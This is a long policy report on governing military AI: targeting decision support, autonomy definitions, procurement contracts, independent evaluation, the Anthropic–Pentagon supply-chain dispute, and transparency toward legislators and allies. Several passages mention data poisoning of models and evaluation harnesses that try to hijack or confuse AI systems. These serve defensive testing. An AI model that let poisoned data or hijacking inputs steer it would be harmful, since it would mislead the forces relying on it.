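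Claims about what Claude contributed to particular strikes need stronger evidence. A model that summarises reports, one that ranks targets and one that suggests a weapon affect a decision very differently, and "used in the operation" could describe any of them. The use of AI in a campaign also does not show that it caused a mistaken strike. Investigators would need the material the model received, its output, the other information available to the officers, and a record of how long the officers reviewed each recommendation. Without these records, investigators could not tell a bad recommendation from out-of-date intelligence or a poor decision by a commander.

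According to Human Rights Watch, Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involvement. This stated red line would not have ruled out a program that recommends targets for an officer to approve, however persuasive its recommendations.

Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap, because targeting software can fall outside its requirement for senior approval. The directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon system. Where the software is part of one, the directive treats finding, identifying and prioritising targets as semi-autonomous functions, as long as an operator keeps control of target selection. Semi-autonomous systems are subject to testing rules and a legal review, but they do not need senior approval.

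CSIS proposes broadening the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or in a command system. This would add software that sends armed drones to attack without human approval, but not software that recommends strikes to an operator, even if the operator approves every one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions, but any definition based on who gives final approval is poorly suited to measuring how much the software influences that approval.

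The MOD avoids part of this problem because JSP 936 applies to decision-support tools whether or not they count as weapons. The MOD advises teams to identify an operator's other sources of information, so that they can judge how much influence the AI may exert and include it in the risk analysis. For the target program, testers could give officers the same cases with and without its ranking and measure how often their choices change. If the ranking changes many decisions, the program needs evidence closer to what a weapon needs.

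### When a tool drifts into a riskier use

A tool can also change category after approval. Suppose the army first uses the vehicle-flagging tool to count traffic, where an error spoils a statistic. Analysts then start forwarding flags to patrols, so an error can send soldiers to the wrong farm. In the third month, an artillery unit asks for the same feed to help it find targets. An error can now kill the farmer, even though the software, camera and test scores have not changed.

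In principle, British rules address this, because JSP 936 requires teams to re-examine how people exercise control and who is accountable when the context changes. But each new recipient may see the feed as a small convenience, and perhaps nobody will tell the risk owner. The army could make drift easier to catch by approving a list of recipients as well as a purpose. Adding the artillery unit would then automatically count as a new use case that needs its own rating and evidence.

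The American directive has a narrower safeguard. An approved autonomous weapon needs another senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it beyond the original approval. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. But a traffic counter that is repurposed to aid artillery did not start as a weapon and might not become an autonomous one, in which case neither rule would apply.

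### The case for one rule

The best argument for a single policy is that separate categories give programme teams an incentive to choose the one with easier requirements. A team can add a button that lets an operator nominally select each target, call the weapon semi-autonomous, and avoid the senior review. If the operator has two seconds to decide and no source of information besides the weapon itself, the button affects the weapon's classification more than the choice of target.

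Public evidence cannot show how often this happens. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet required the senior review. Perhaps no programme had proposed a weapon that needed one, or programmes had designed or labelled their weapons to avoid it. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon.

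There are some checks on labelling. The directive calls for acquisition guidance that makes programmes document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a military service or agency asks. The department could strengthen these checks by having people outside the programme examine a sample of the exemptions. Congress has already tightened the rules on waivers in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, and the Institute for Law & AI counts this provision among the act's notable parts. The department must tell congressional committees which weapon received a waiver, why, and for how long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Those reports will not cover weapons that never entered the review.

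Putting every use case through the strictest process would remove the incentive to mislabel, but it would greatly increase reviewers' workload. Two senior reviews for each of the US department's 378 AI use cases would mean 756 decisions, or about three every working day for a year. Officials would have less time for the few systems that most need their attention, and might start approving cases by habit, as an operator facing too many flags might.

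A better policy would set minimum rules for every use and add requirements for riskier ones. Every tool could have a named owner, a stated purpose, a record of its tests, a way to report failures and a way to stop using it. Those rules would add little work for the pay office. The Senate committee's draft bill goes further for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang writes that it would require people to be able to supervise systems, intervene and take manual control, and would require systems to record the data and logic used to select targets. The draft would also set up a central record of failures and near misses. The House version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon, and Liang called the provisions' path through Congress uncertain.

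Even a minimum rule has to be interpreted for each system. If the rule is that a person can stop the system, closing a web page is enough for a chatbot, but an interceptor needs a control that works within seconds and a supervisor who knows when to use it. A single required response time would be too strict for the chatbot or too weak for the interceptor.

### Working with allies

Allies have good reason to want common rules, because they exchange data and fight together. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares several standards for the human role. The American standard requires appropriate human judgement, the British one requires meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context, and NATO's combines appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility. All three allow for different uses, and a system could meet one government's interpretation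 but fail another's.

Australia has taken a somewhat different approach. Its 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons describes a "system of control" that spreads human decisions across a weapon's life. Controls begin with design and legal review and continue through training, rules of engagement and evaluation after use. This suits the interceptor, whose crew must make most of its decisions before the missile arrives. However, each official may assume that someone at another stage has exercised the necessary judgement.

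The title of The Cove's article implies that Australia has yet to choose its standard for command responsibility in algorithmic targeting. This is the article's argument, not government policy. The choice would matter if, for example, an American target program sent a recommendation to an Australian ship. The Americans may regard the program as decision support that needs no senior review. The Australian commander still has to decide whether the strike is lawful under Australia's obligations, and may have only a location and a score to go on.

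Two countries can interpret "appropriate" differently, so identical rules alone would not solve this. It would help the commander more to know what the program is approved for, the conditions it was tested in, its known failures and the source of the recommendation. Allies could agree to share at least this information and still set their own approval levels. If the American owner cannot share enough of it, the Australian crew can treat the recommendation as a lead and look for independent evidence before firing.

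## How can a defence ministry trust AI it buys from a company?

A ministry that buys a commercial model depends on evidence that someone else holds, as does an Australian commander who receives a target from an American program. If the army had bought the vehicle-flagging tool as a finished product, it could still test it on its own clips, but the company would know far more about how the tool was likely to fail.

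### What the buyer cannot see

The company may treat its training data as a trade secret. The army then cannot check whether its test clips were also used in training. If they were, the model may score highly because it has memorised them. The army also cannot trace a poisoned clip to its source.

The company's internal tests are also mostly hidden, and the published score may be the best of several, even if nobody falsified anything. Suppose developers train 20 versions of the tool, each of which truly finds 90 per cent of vehicles, and test each on 500 clips. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best will typically score about 92.5 per cent by luck. An army that sees only that score will expect too much of the tool.

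Updates can make the army's own test results out of date. If the tool runs on the company's servers, the company can replace the model overnight without changing what analysts see on screen, and the army's test report would then describe a model its analysts no longer use.

Even the seller may be unable to answer a ministry's questions about a product, because many products contain a model from another company. CSIS's 2026 brief *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* recommends that sellers of larger systems disclose which outside models and components they use and in which countries the computing takes place, and update this information whenever something important changes. Without it, the UK Ministry of Defence could find that another country's export rules restrict a system it has already paid for.

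### What a contract can secure

In April 2026 the MOD opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of six and a half years to award. Faster buying leaves less time to discover what a contract omits. Under JSP 936, the MOD's buyers are already meant to consider access to data, algorithms and models, but CSIS says the ministry's standard conditions were designed for patents, designs and technical documents and do not properly cover training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

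CSIS proposes standard clauses to fill the gap:

- **Rights:** the contract states what the ministry may do with the training data, weights, test data and settings.
- **Escrow:** a neutral third party holds copies, which the ministry can recover if the supplier fails or refuses access.
- **Notice:** the supplier must warn the ministry a minimum time before it withdraws the service or materially changes it.
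- **Portability:** the supplier provides the tools and documents needed to run the model elsewhere.
- **Upkeep:** the ministry sets money aside from the start for monitoring and retraining, and agrees in advance what will prompt a retraining decision and who will make it.

These rights cost money, and some suppliers will refuse to sell them. A small company's model may be its only valuable asset, and CSIS acknowledges that existing terms on intellectual property can put such firms at a disadvantage. Escrow is useful only if the ministry has the computers and specialists to run what it recovers. A notice clause gives the army time to retest, but the supplier can warn only of changes it knows about; for example, it may announce that a new version performs better in snow without realising that it also misses half the trucks.

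CSIS bases its proposals on policy analysis and gives no example of a defence AI contract in which the full set of clauses has worked. The proposals still address a real weakness, because access that depends on a supplier's goodwill is least reliable during a dispute.

### Documents and fixed versions

A model card is the easiest remedy, because the supplier already knows the model's intended use and test results and can write them down quickly. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has released Bailo, a free program that stores models with their cards and puts each card through a technical review and a policy review. But reviewers can check only what the card contains. If the supplier never filmed a vehicle under a camouflage net, it may not know that the model fails to recognise one, and can honestly leave nets off its list of known failures.

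The army can prevent silent updates by installing one version of the model on its own computers, testing it, and refusing any replacement until it has tested that too. In the meantime, it goes without improvements and security fixes, and the model can become less accurate as the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage.

To reduce the delay, CSIS wants a faster approval route for routine updates, such as retraining on new data from the same operational domain. A new domain or a redesigned model would still need more thorough checks. The distinction is sensible, but the supplier's description of an update is a poor guide to its effects. The army should use the faster route only if the new version also passes the old tests.

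### Independent evaluators

Interviewees in British defence and security compared suppliers who vouch for their own products to students marking their own homework. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) examines who else could check those products. The researchers work at the Alan Turing Institute's security centre and Imperial College London, which also supported the study. Between August and October 2025, they reviewed government guidance and public information on the market, and held 15 interviews with officials and industry providers. The study covers intelligence agencies and police as well as the armed forces.

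National security organisations adopted AI early and mostly check it themselves. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in defence's wider testing and legal review, but described its AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". Defence lacks specialists, secure computers and suitable data, so several interviewees called outside help "critical". One said colleagues see assurance as "standing still" and value it less than delivering a system.

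The study compares several arrangements:

| Who checks | Main benefit | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry staff | They build lasting expertise and know the ministry's needs | Expensive to set up, and knowledge may stay in one department |
| An outside company | Available at once, with a choice of methods | No certificate shows which companies are competent |
| Both | The ministry sets the standard and validates the company's work | Staff may not trust the outside assessors |
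| A public test laboratory | Specialists can start quickly | Queues, and a civilian focus may miss problems in military systems |
| A contest between models | Picks out the best candidates | Hard to test a model built into a larger platform |

Outside evaluators often face the same obstacle as the ministry. Karner and colleagues found that these evaluators have limited access to training data and to details of how forces will use a system. Many evaluation jobs also require security clearance, which limits the choice of evaluator. Some buyers assume that anything they can buy has already passed an assurance check.

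Hiring an evaluator can also add another company that the ministry has to trust. British police went to the National Physical Laboratory for independent tests of live facial recognition, and the laboratory subcontracted a private company. Even if that company's work was excellent, the police then needed reason to trust it as well as the software. The study recommends certifying assurance providers, and CSIS recommends publishing what evidence is adequate at each of the MOD's risk levels. CSIS also recommends that the ministry hire evaluators under contracts separate from those for the AI they examine, because an evaluator paid by the supplier has a reason to please it.

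The interviews are good evidence of what officials and companies find difficult, but 15 interviews across three sectors are too few to show how common each problem is. The study also did not measure whether outside evaluators find faults that ministry staff miss, which is what a buyer would most like to know before paying for an evaluator.

### The buyer's own tests

A ministry can learn a lot about a model without seeing inside it, by testing it on secret cases that resemble the intended use. Britain's Defence AI Centre launched its AI Model Arena in November 2025 for this purpose. Suppliers compete on defence tasks, in tests that include varied inputs and attempts to mislead the models. According to CSIS, the arena is still a pilot without permanent funding, and there is no set process for using its results in later monitoring.

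On 11 March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked industry for an "evaluation harness", a common system that could run the same tests on any company's AI. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the request, made jointly with the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, specified "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". The system was meant to show whether people working with AI do better than either alone, simulate poor networks, and automatically try to hijack or confuse the models.

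DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) calls the programme MYSTIC DEPOT. The government also wanted new benchmarks for work from unclassified to top secret, with "gaming resistance" so that suppliers cannot simply train for the test. Companies had until 24 March to respond.

Such a system would let the department compare suppliers by its own criteria. But it is meant to serve many programmes, so the army would still need clips of its own border to judge the vehicle-flagging tool. Frequent updates would also be expensive to test. If the company released a new version every month, showing that each one had a failure rate below 1 per cent would take at least 3,588 trials a year, all without a failure. The buyer's tests can still miss data poisoning.

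As the Pentagon looked for a replacement for Anthropic's Claude, heavy users of its AI tried rival models, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). The models answered the same prompts differently, and users got better results by adapting the prompts to each one. A ministry that changes supplier therefore has to rewrite and retest its prompts as well as test the new model. The official who described the tests would not release any scores.

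### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department began negotiating over putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

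On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the department's new AI strategy, which also pressed for speed. It ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so suppliers could no longer set their own limits on lawful military use. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail what followed.

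Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a company from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it.

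Formal designations followed in early March under two laws, and the department told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said even starting the transition would take more than a month because forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

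Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He objected to the company's terms and its conduct in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation.

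Anthropic replied that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, or see the department's prompts. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August the federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not change an installed model. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and the new model completely replaces the old one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them, without first giving it a chance to respond. She noted that on 4 March, a day after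 the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". She accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in that case, a procurement security law of 2018, is broader than the one in the California case, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever their motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

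In response to the point about installed models, the majority said that the department will need newer versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each version through training. The judges also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. They had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, so only one of the two designations stood.

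Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as a defence against deliberate, deceptive subversion, not against a contractor that openly enforces its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry group that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for other companies that want to sell to the military. At the May hearing, the majority had also worried that AI is unpredictable. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Concern about unpredictability applies to every company's language models, so it cannot by itself justify excluding one of them.

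On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the advance notice the law requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No later ruling appears to have become public by early December.

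### Who should set the conditions of use?

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose a company's executives. If each supplier adds its own limits, a commander may have to work out during an operation which rules apply to which part of a system. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms. Even so, a military planner has reason to avoid a tool if some uses require calling the supplier for permission.

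Anthropic's best argument is that a maker knows how its product fails. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing military expertise. The company judged that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so in Anthropic's view the department could have had unrestricted AI without forcing Anthropic to provide it.

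Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, rest on different kinds of claim. Testing can partly establish how reliable an autonomous weapon is, and Anthropic's warning about reliability resembles a statement of an operational design domain. If the department thought the warning too cautious, it could look for evidence that the model works in that use. Better test results would not settle the surveillance question, because a more accurate model could make mass surveillance more effective. In a democracy, deciding how much surveillance a government may carry out is mainly a job for legislators. Anthropic says the law has not caught up, while the government says a supplier has no mandate to fill the gap.

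An "any lawful use" clause permits a ministry to use a model for any lawful purpose, but doesn't show that the model is fit for a particular one. Firing on a military target may be lawful even if the model used to select it has never passed a test in snow. Whoever sets the conditions of use, the ministry needs the supplier to report the failures it knows about. The supplier may keep quiet if it expects to be punished for raising concerns, and the ministry may doubt the supplier's warnings if it fears losing the model over a disagreement. A contract could help by requiring the supplier to disclose known failures regardless of which uses the two sides agree to permit.

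## What can a defence organisation show to outsiders?

A ministry often cannot see how a supplier's model performed in tests, and legislators, allies and the public have similar difficulty getting information from the ministry. The MOD directive JSP 936 requires defence to be "seen to be ethical" and as transparent as security allows. Security allows more openness about some kinds of information than others.

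| What the ministry releases | What an outsider can check | What an enemy could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Whether a standard exists and who answers for meeting it | Little, unless the rules include exact limits for opening fire |
| A list of uses | Where the forces use AI, and whether a risky use has escaped review | Which units and suppliers to attack |
| Test results | Whether the evidence supports the use | The conditions in which a system fails |
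| Incidents and harm | Whether the controls work in practice | Which tricks worked, and when |

Rules are usually safe to publish. An army can announce that the crew of an automatic interceptor sets its limits beforehand and can stop it. The army should keep the actual limits secret, because an enemy who knew the speed at which the software classifies an object as a missile could fly just below that speed.

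Test results are harder to release. Suppose the vehicle-flagging tool finds 90 per cent of uncovered vehicles but only 50 per cent of those under nets. If one vehicle in ten has a net, the tool finds 86 per cent overall. An enemy who reads the separate figures can put a net over every vehicle and cut detection to 50 per cent. The greater danger is revealing a weakness that nobody would guess, such as a particular paint or camera angle, because any army would think of nets without help.

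### Rules with missing pages

Britain and the United States both publish general rules, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, its manual on testing AI, and Part 1 of Britain's JSP 936. The public version of JSP 936 withholds some information from outsiders by replacing references to other documents with the words "extant internal policy", though the Ministry of Defence says this makes no material difference. For example, JSP 936 requires clear routes to redress where AI may affect people's well-being, "as laid out in" one of these unnamed policies, so readers cannot tell from the public version what those routes are.

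The method for rating risk has also been hard to see. JSP 936 sets out which officials must approve each level of ethical risk, but in November 2024 the preliminary guidance on assessing that risk was available only inside the ministry. An outsider could see that a critical risk needs approval at the top of the department, but not how a team decides that a risk is critical.

The ministry also publishes the minutes of its AI ethics panel, which brings in outside specialists to advise on policy. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024) covers a meeting that May. Five outside specialists attended, including an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems. The director of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, was among those who declined. The ministry had discussed publishing the members' conflicts of interest but had not yet compiled them.

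The panel considered how to buy AI urgently during a conflict. One speaker suggested that clearer explanations might have to make up for shorter testing. The minutes also record the view that it would be "questionable" to trade reliability for speed. These two views could lead to quite different decisions about an untested targeting tool, but the minutes do not attribute either view, name any AI system, or record which view the ministry accepted. An outsider can see that the ministry heard a serious objection, but cannot tell whether the objection changed anything.

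### Which uses appear on a public list

Britain's main public list of algorithmic tools consists of records that public bodies complete using a common form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) includes the Ministry of Defence in the first phase of compulsory use. Once a tool reaches the pilot stage, departments must publish a record if it interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public.

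The policy defines the public as anyone, whatever their nationality or location. Read literally, this definition could include a farmer across the border whom the vehicle-flagging tool mistakes for a target. But the policy also applies the exemptions in freedom of information law, which protect defence and national security. A department should normally publish a vaguer description or mark the sensitive part as exempt and give a reason. It can withhold the whole record in the rare case where even a tool's existence is secret.

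The minister Feryal Clark (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Public Sector*, that there were over 70 records across the public sector. Seven months later, Murray (2026) wrote in *Government Departments* that the compulsory scheme was still being phased in.

One Ministry of Defence record, *MOD: Textio*, describes a commercial program that suggests better wording for job adverts. The ministry discloses that 2,556 managers had registered to use it, that it relies partly on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and that it stores data in the United States. It also explains that a breach could identify defence staff, a risk it rated as low. But the record states of the program's performance that "Textio does not share its results."

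The ministry cannot publish results that its supplier withholds. It told Parliament in January 2025 that it was "not privy to the specific programming" of the software (UK Parliament, 2025). Applicants can still learn from the record that AI helped to write an advert and that a manager chose the final words, but nobody can use it to check whether the adverts improved.

Defence bodies have differed over whether to name the AI tools they use. The SSRO, which regulates defence contracts awarded without competition, publishes a statement about its use of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The officials running Britain's Strategic Defence Review refused to name the AI that helped them analyse public submissions. Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed* reports their argument that disclosure would probably harm "current and future strategy development and operational capability". One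 version of this argument is plausible, since someone who knew the model might write a submission designed to manipulate it. The officials also relied on a commercial exemption, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

American civilian agencies publish much longer lists. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 uses, none in the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), exempts the department from submitting or publishing an inventory. A separate exclusion covers AI in any agency's national security systems.

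The first exemption is broader than secrecy requires, because it covers a tool based on who owns it, regardless of what it does. The US veterans department has to list its AI, and its public catalogue has 367 entries (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). An audit made the Pentagon's comparable total, 378, public without listing the systems. If both departments used the same chatbot to answer questions about pay, only the veterans department would have to list it.

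OMB's rules for civilian agencies would suit many of the Pentagon's office tools. Under these rules, an agency that cannot release one detail must still release the rest, and it may not hide a use to prevent embarrassment or conceal a violation of the law. A related OMB rule on waivers does apply to the Pentagon. An agency's AI chief can excuse a high-impact use from minimum safeguards, but the agency must publish a summary of the reason. If the use is secret, the agency must still publish how many such uses have waivers and how many safeguards it waived for each.

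Even a complete list of AI uses can mislead a legislator who reads only the total. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425 in a year, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had reported more of its research projects and had not greatly changed its actual use of AI.

### Test results, incidents and harm

The civilian inventories do not include test results. For a high-impact use in full operation, OMB asks whether the agency tested it beforehand, whether anyone reviewed it independently and whether people can appeal. An agency can answer yes to all three questions even if the tool performed badly.

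The Pentagon's operational test office has long published an unclassified annual report on major programmes, but some of the most informative figures about military AI came out less formally. The press reported Maven's accuracy figures, and a general disclosed those for the Air Force's experimental targeting programme in remarks. Figures disclosed this way may not include the number of trials or the test conditions, which limits what outsiders can conclude from them.

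In October 2025 Britain had an opportunity to publish something more systematic, because the senior officers for responsible AI in 17 defence organisations now submit annual statements that evidence must support. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first set. It acknowledges some problems, including a shortage of qualified staff, but it leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the ministry's progress:

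- **Systems:** it names no AI system and gives no total.
- **Test results:** it gives none, even in summary.
- **Incidents:** it describes local officers who can report AI incidents, but not how many they reported.
- **Organisations:** it attributes findings to "most" of the 17, or "a minority", without identifying them.
- **Recommendations:** it promises action on "the report's recommendations" but contains no list of them.

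The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. That may be true, but readers have no measure of either. Without naming any system, the ministry could state how many uses fall into each risk category, how many it refused or halted, how many lack required evidence, and how many incidents caused injury. Combined totals for 17 organisations would help an enemy very little.

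Incident totals need context. Suppose a ministry reports 12 AI incidents one year and 30 the next. If use rose from 1,000 hours to 5,000, the rate halved, from 12 incidents per 1,000 hours to six. The rise could also mean that staff had become more willing to report mistakes, and publishing only the count gives them a reason to report less.

After a disaster, a government may release far more than it would in routine reporting. The public inquiry into the loss of the British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, revealed unfinished safety work, an adviser who had not read the evidence, and the names of the companies involved. In the United States, the Senate committee's draft defence bill would create a central record of AI failures and near misses. Legislators or inspectors could spot patterns sooner if they had access to it.

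Outsiders can establish little when a government releases almost nothing about its military AI, as in Israel's case. Marijan cites journalists' accounts in which operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target that AI recommended. Because Israel has not disclosed details of its systems or procedures, she cannot tell how typical those accounts are. Without those details, critics cannot prove that such brief reviews were common, and Israel has no public evidence to rebut the claim.

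### When the evidence has to stay secret

JSP 936 recognises that some evidence cannot be public and calls for "alternative strategies" to give people enough understanding. The main alternatives are to show the evidence to a smaller group or to publish only some of it.

Cleared inspectors can examine the raw test data and question the operators. Their conclusions depend heavily on how many systems they examine. Suppose a ministry has 100 AI systems, five of which lack proper test evidence. An inspector who examines ten at random has about a 42 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five, and would have to examine 45 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. The inspector also needs the ministry's full secret list of AI systems, because a system missing from the list cannot be sampled.

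Legislators can compel answers and withhold money, which an inspector usually cannot. Under JSP 936, senior defence leaders review the risks and keep the evidence, which gives assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". Members of Parliament therefore receive a conclusion that has passed through the people whose work they are meant to check. The American rule on autonomous weapons informs legislators more directly, because the defence department must report each waiver to congressional committees. Committees that receive this information in secret still cannot tell voters what persuaded or alarmed them.

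Auditors can examine systems privately and publish their findings. A Senate committee requested the audit that produced the figure of 378 uses, and GAO examined some of those uses, including automatic target recognition and AI agents. It then published its conclusions about how the department oversees its AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the responsible office had filled three of its ten posts. Legislators can act on this staffing figure, and publishing it does not help an enemy fool a drone. However, the figure does not show how easily a drone could be fooled, so an audit of oversight cannot replace a technical inspection.

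Court cases also sometimes make information public. The California ruling in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon revealed how the department approves new Claude models. But a lawsuit reveals information about the matter in dispute, which may have little to do with the greatest risks.

A redacted summary for the vehicle-flagging tool might state that the tool met its target in four of five tested conditions and that the army has banned its use in the fifth. The public would learn that the tool has a weakness and that the army has acted on it. The army might still have chosen easy conditions, so an inspector who has seen the full results should confirm that the summary is fair.

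The army could also release the full results later, once engineers have fixed the faults they found or the last unit has stopped using the tool. A fixed delay of, say, two years would be less safe, because version 5 may be as bad at finding vehicles under nets as version 4 was, and publishing the old results would then expose a current weakness. Tying release to a fix would require a final deadline or an outside reviewer, because a ministry could otherwise keep embarrassing results secret by never declaring the faults fixed.

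### Showing evidence to allies

A defence organisation can show an ally more than it can show the public, and the ally may need to see more before acting on another country's information. Before British forces use foreign AI, JSP 936 requires the responsible officer to be satisfied that it meets British policy, and to provide a statement of ethical assurance. The duty is weaker when Britain shares its own AI. The officer then "should" check "as far as possible" that the partner will use it in line with British policy. The directive acknowledges that partners may develop or use AI in ways incompatible with that policy.

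A common certificate could greatly reduce repeated work. If ten allies each shared five systems, they would carry out 450 assessments if every ally assessed every foreign system for itself, but only 50 if they all accepted one assessment of each system.

In February 2023 NATO announced that its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board would develop a certification standard for responsible AI, and aimed to finish it by the end of that year. In November 2024 the MOD still described the board as "developing" the standard.

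A certificate that a developer had followed NATO's principles would not show a Norwegian commander whether a British tool can find vehicles in snow, because the principles set no level of performance. The commander would also need the tool's operational design domain, a summary of its tests and a warning when the model changes. The tool's owner may hesitate to share those details even with an ally, because each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak.

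### Promises between rival states

Rival states have less reason to believe each other and more to lose from sharing test results, so most efforts have concentrated on rules. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not. Its commitments are not legally binding, and include legal reviews, training, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Endorsing states also agree to release "appropriate" information about how they carry out the declaration, but each government decides what is appropriate.

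The declaration appeared during the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in the Netherlands. South Korea hosted the second summit in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed its statement of principles, and that the United States and China did not. Marijan values these meetings because diplomats can explain their concerns and intentions face to face. That is a real benefit, but the meetings provide no way to check whether a government's weapons match its statements.

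Talks between the United States and China produced a more specific but less well documented promise. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

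Without a written text, other governments cannot tell what either side accepted. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each target, or that an officer switched on a weapon an hour earlier. "Military decisions" could include supply orders as well as strikes. If one side later fielded a weapon that chooses its own targets, it could deny having broken a promise. A spoken understanding may still influence the two leaders, and it may be all that either was ready to give, but outsiders cannot hold them to it.

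Even a precise written promise would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a software update can make a drone stop waiting for approval, with no visible change. A state that opened its software to inspection would expose its weaknesses, and could still install a different version after the inspectors left.

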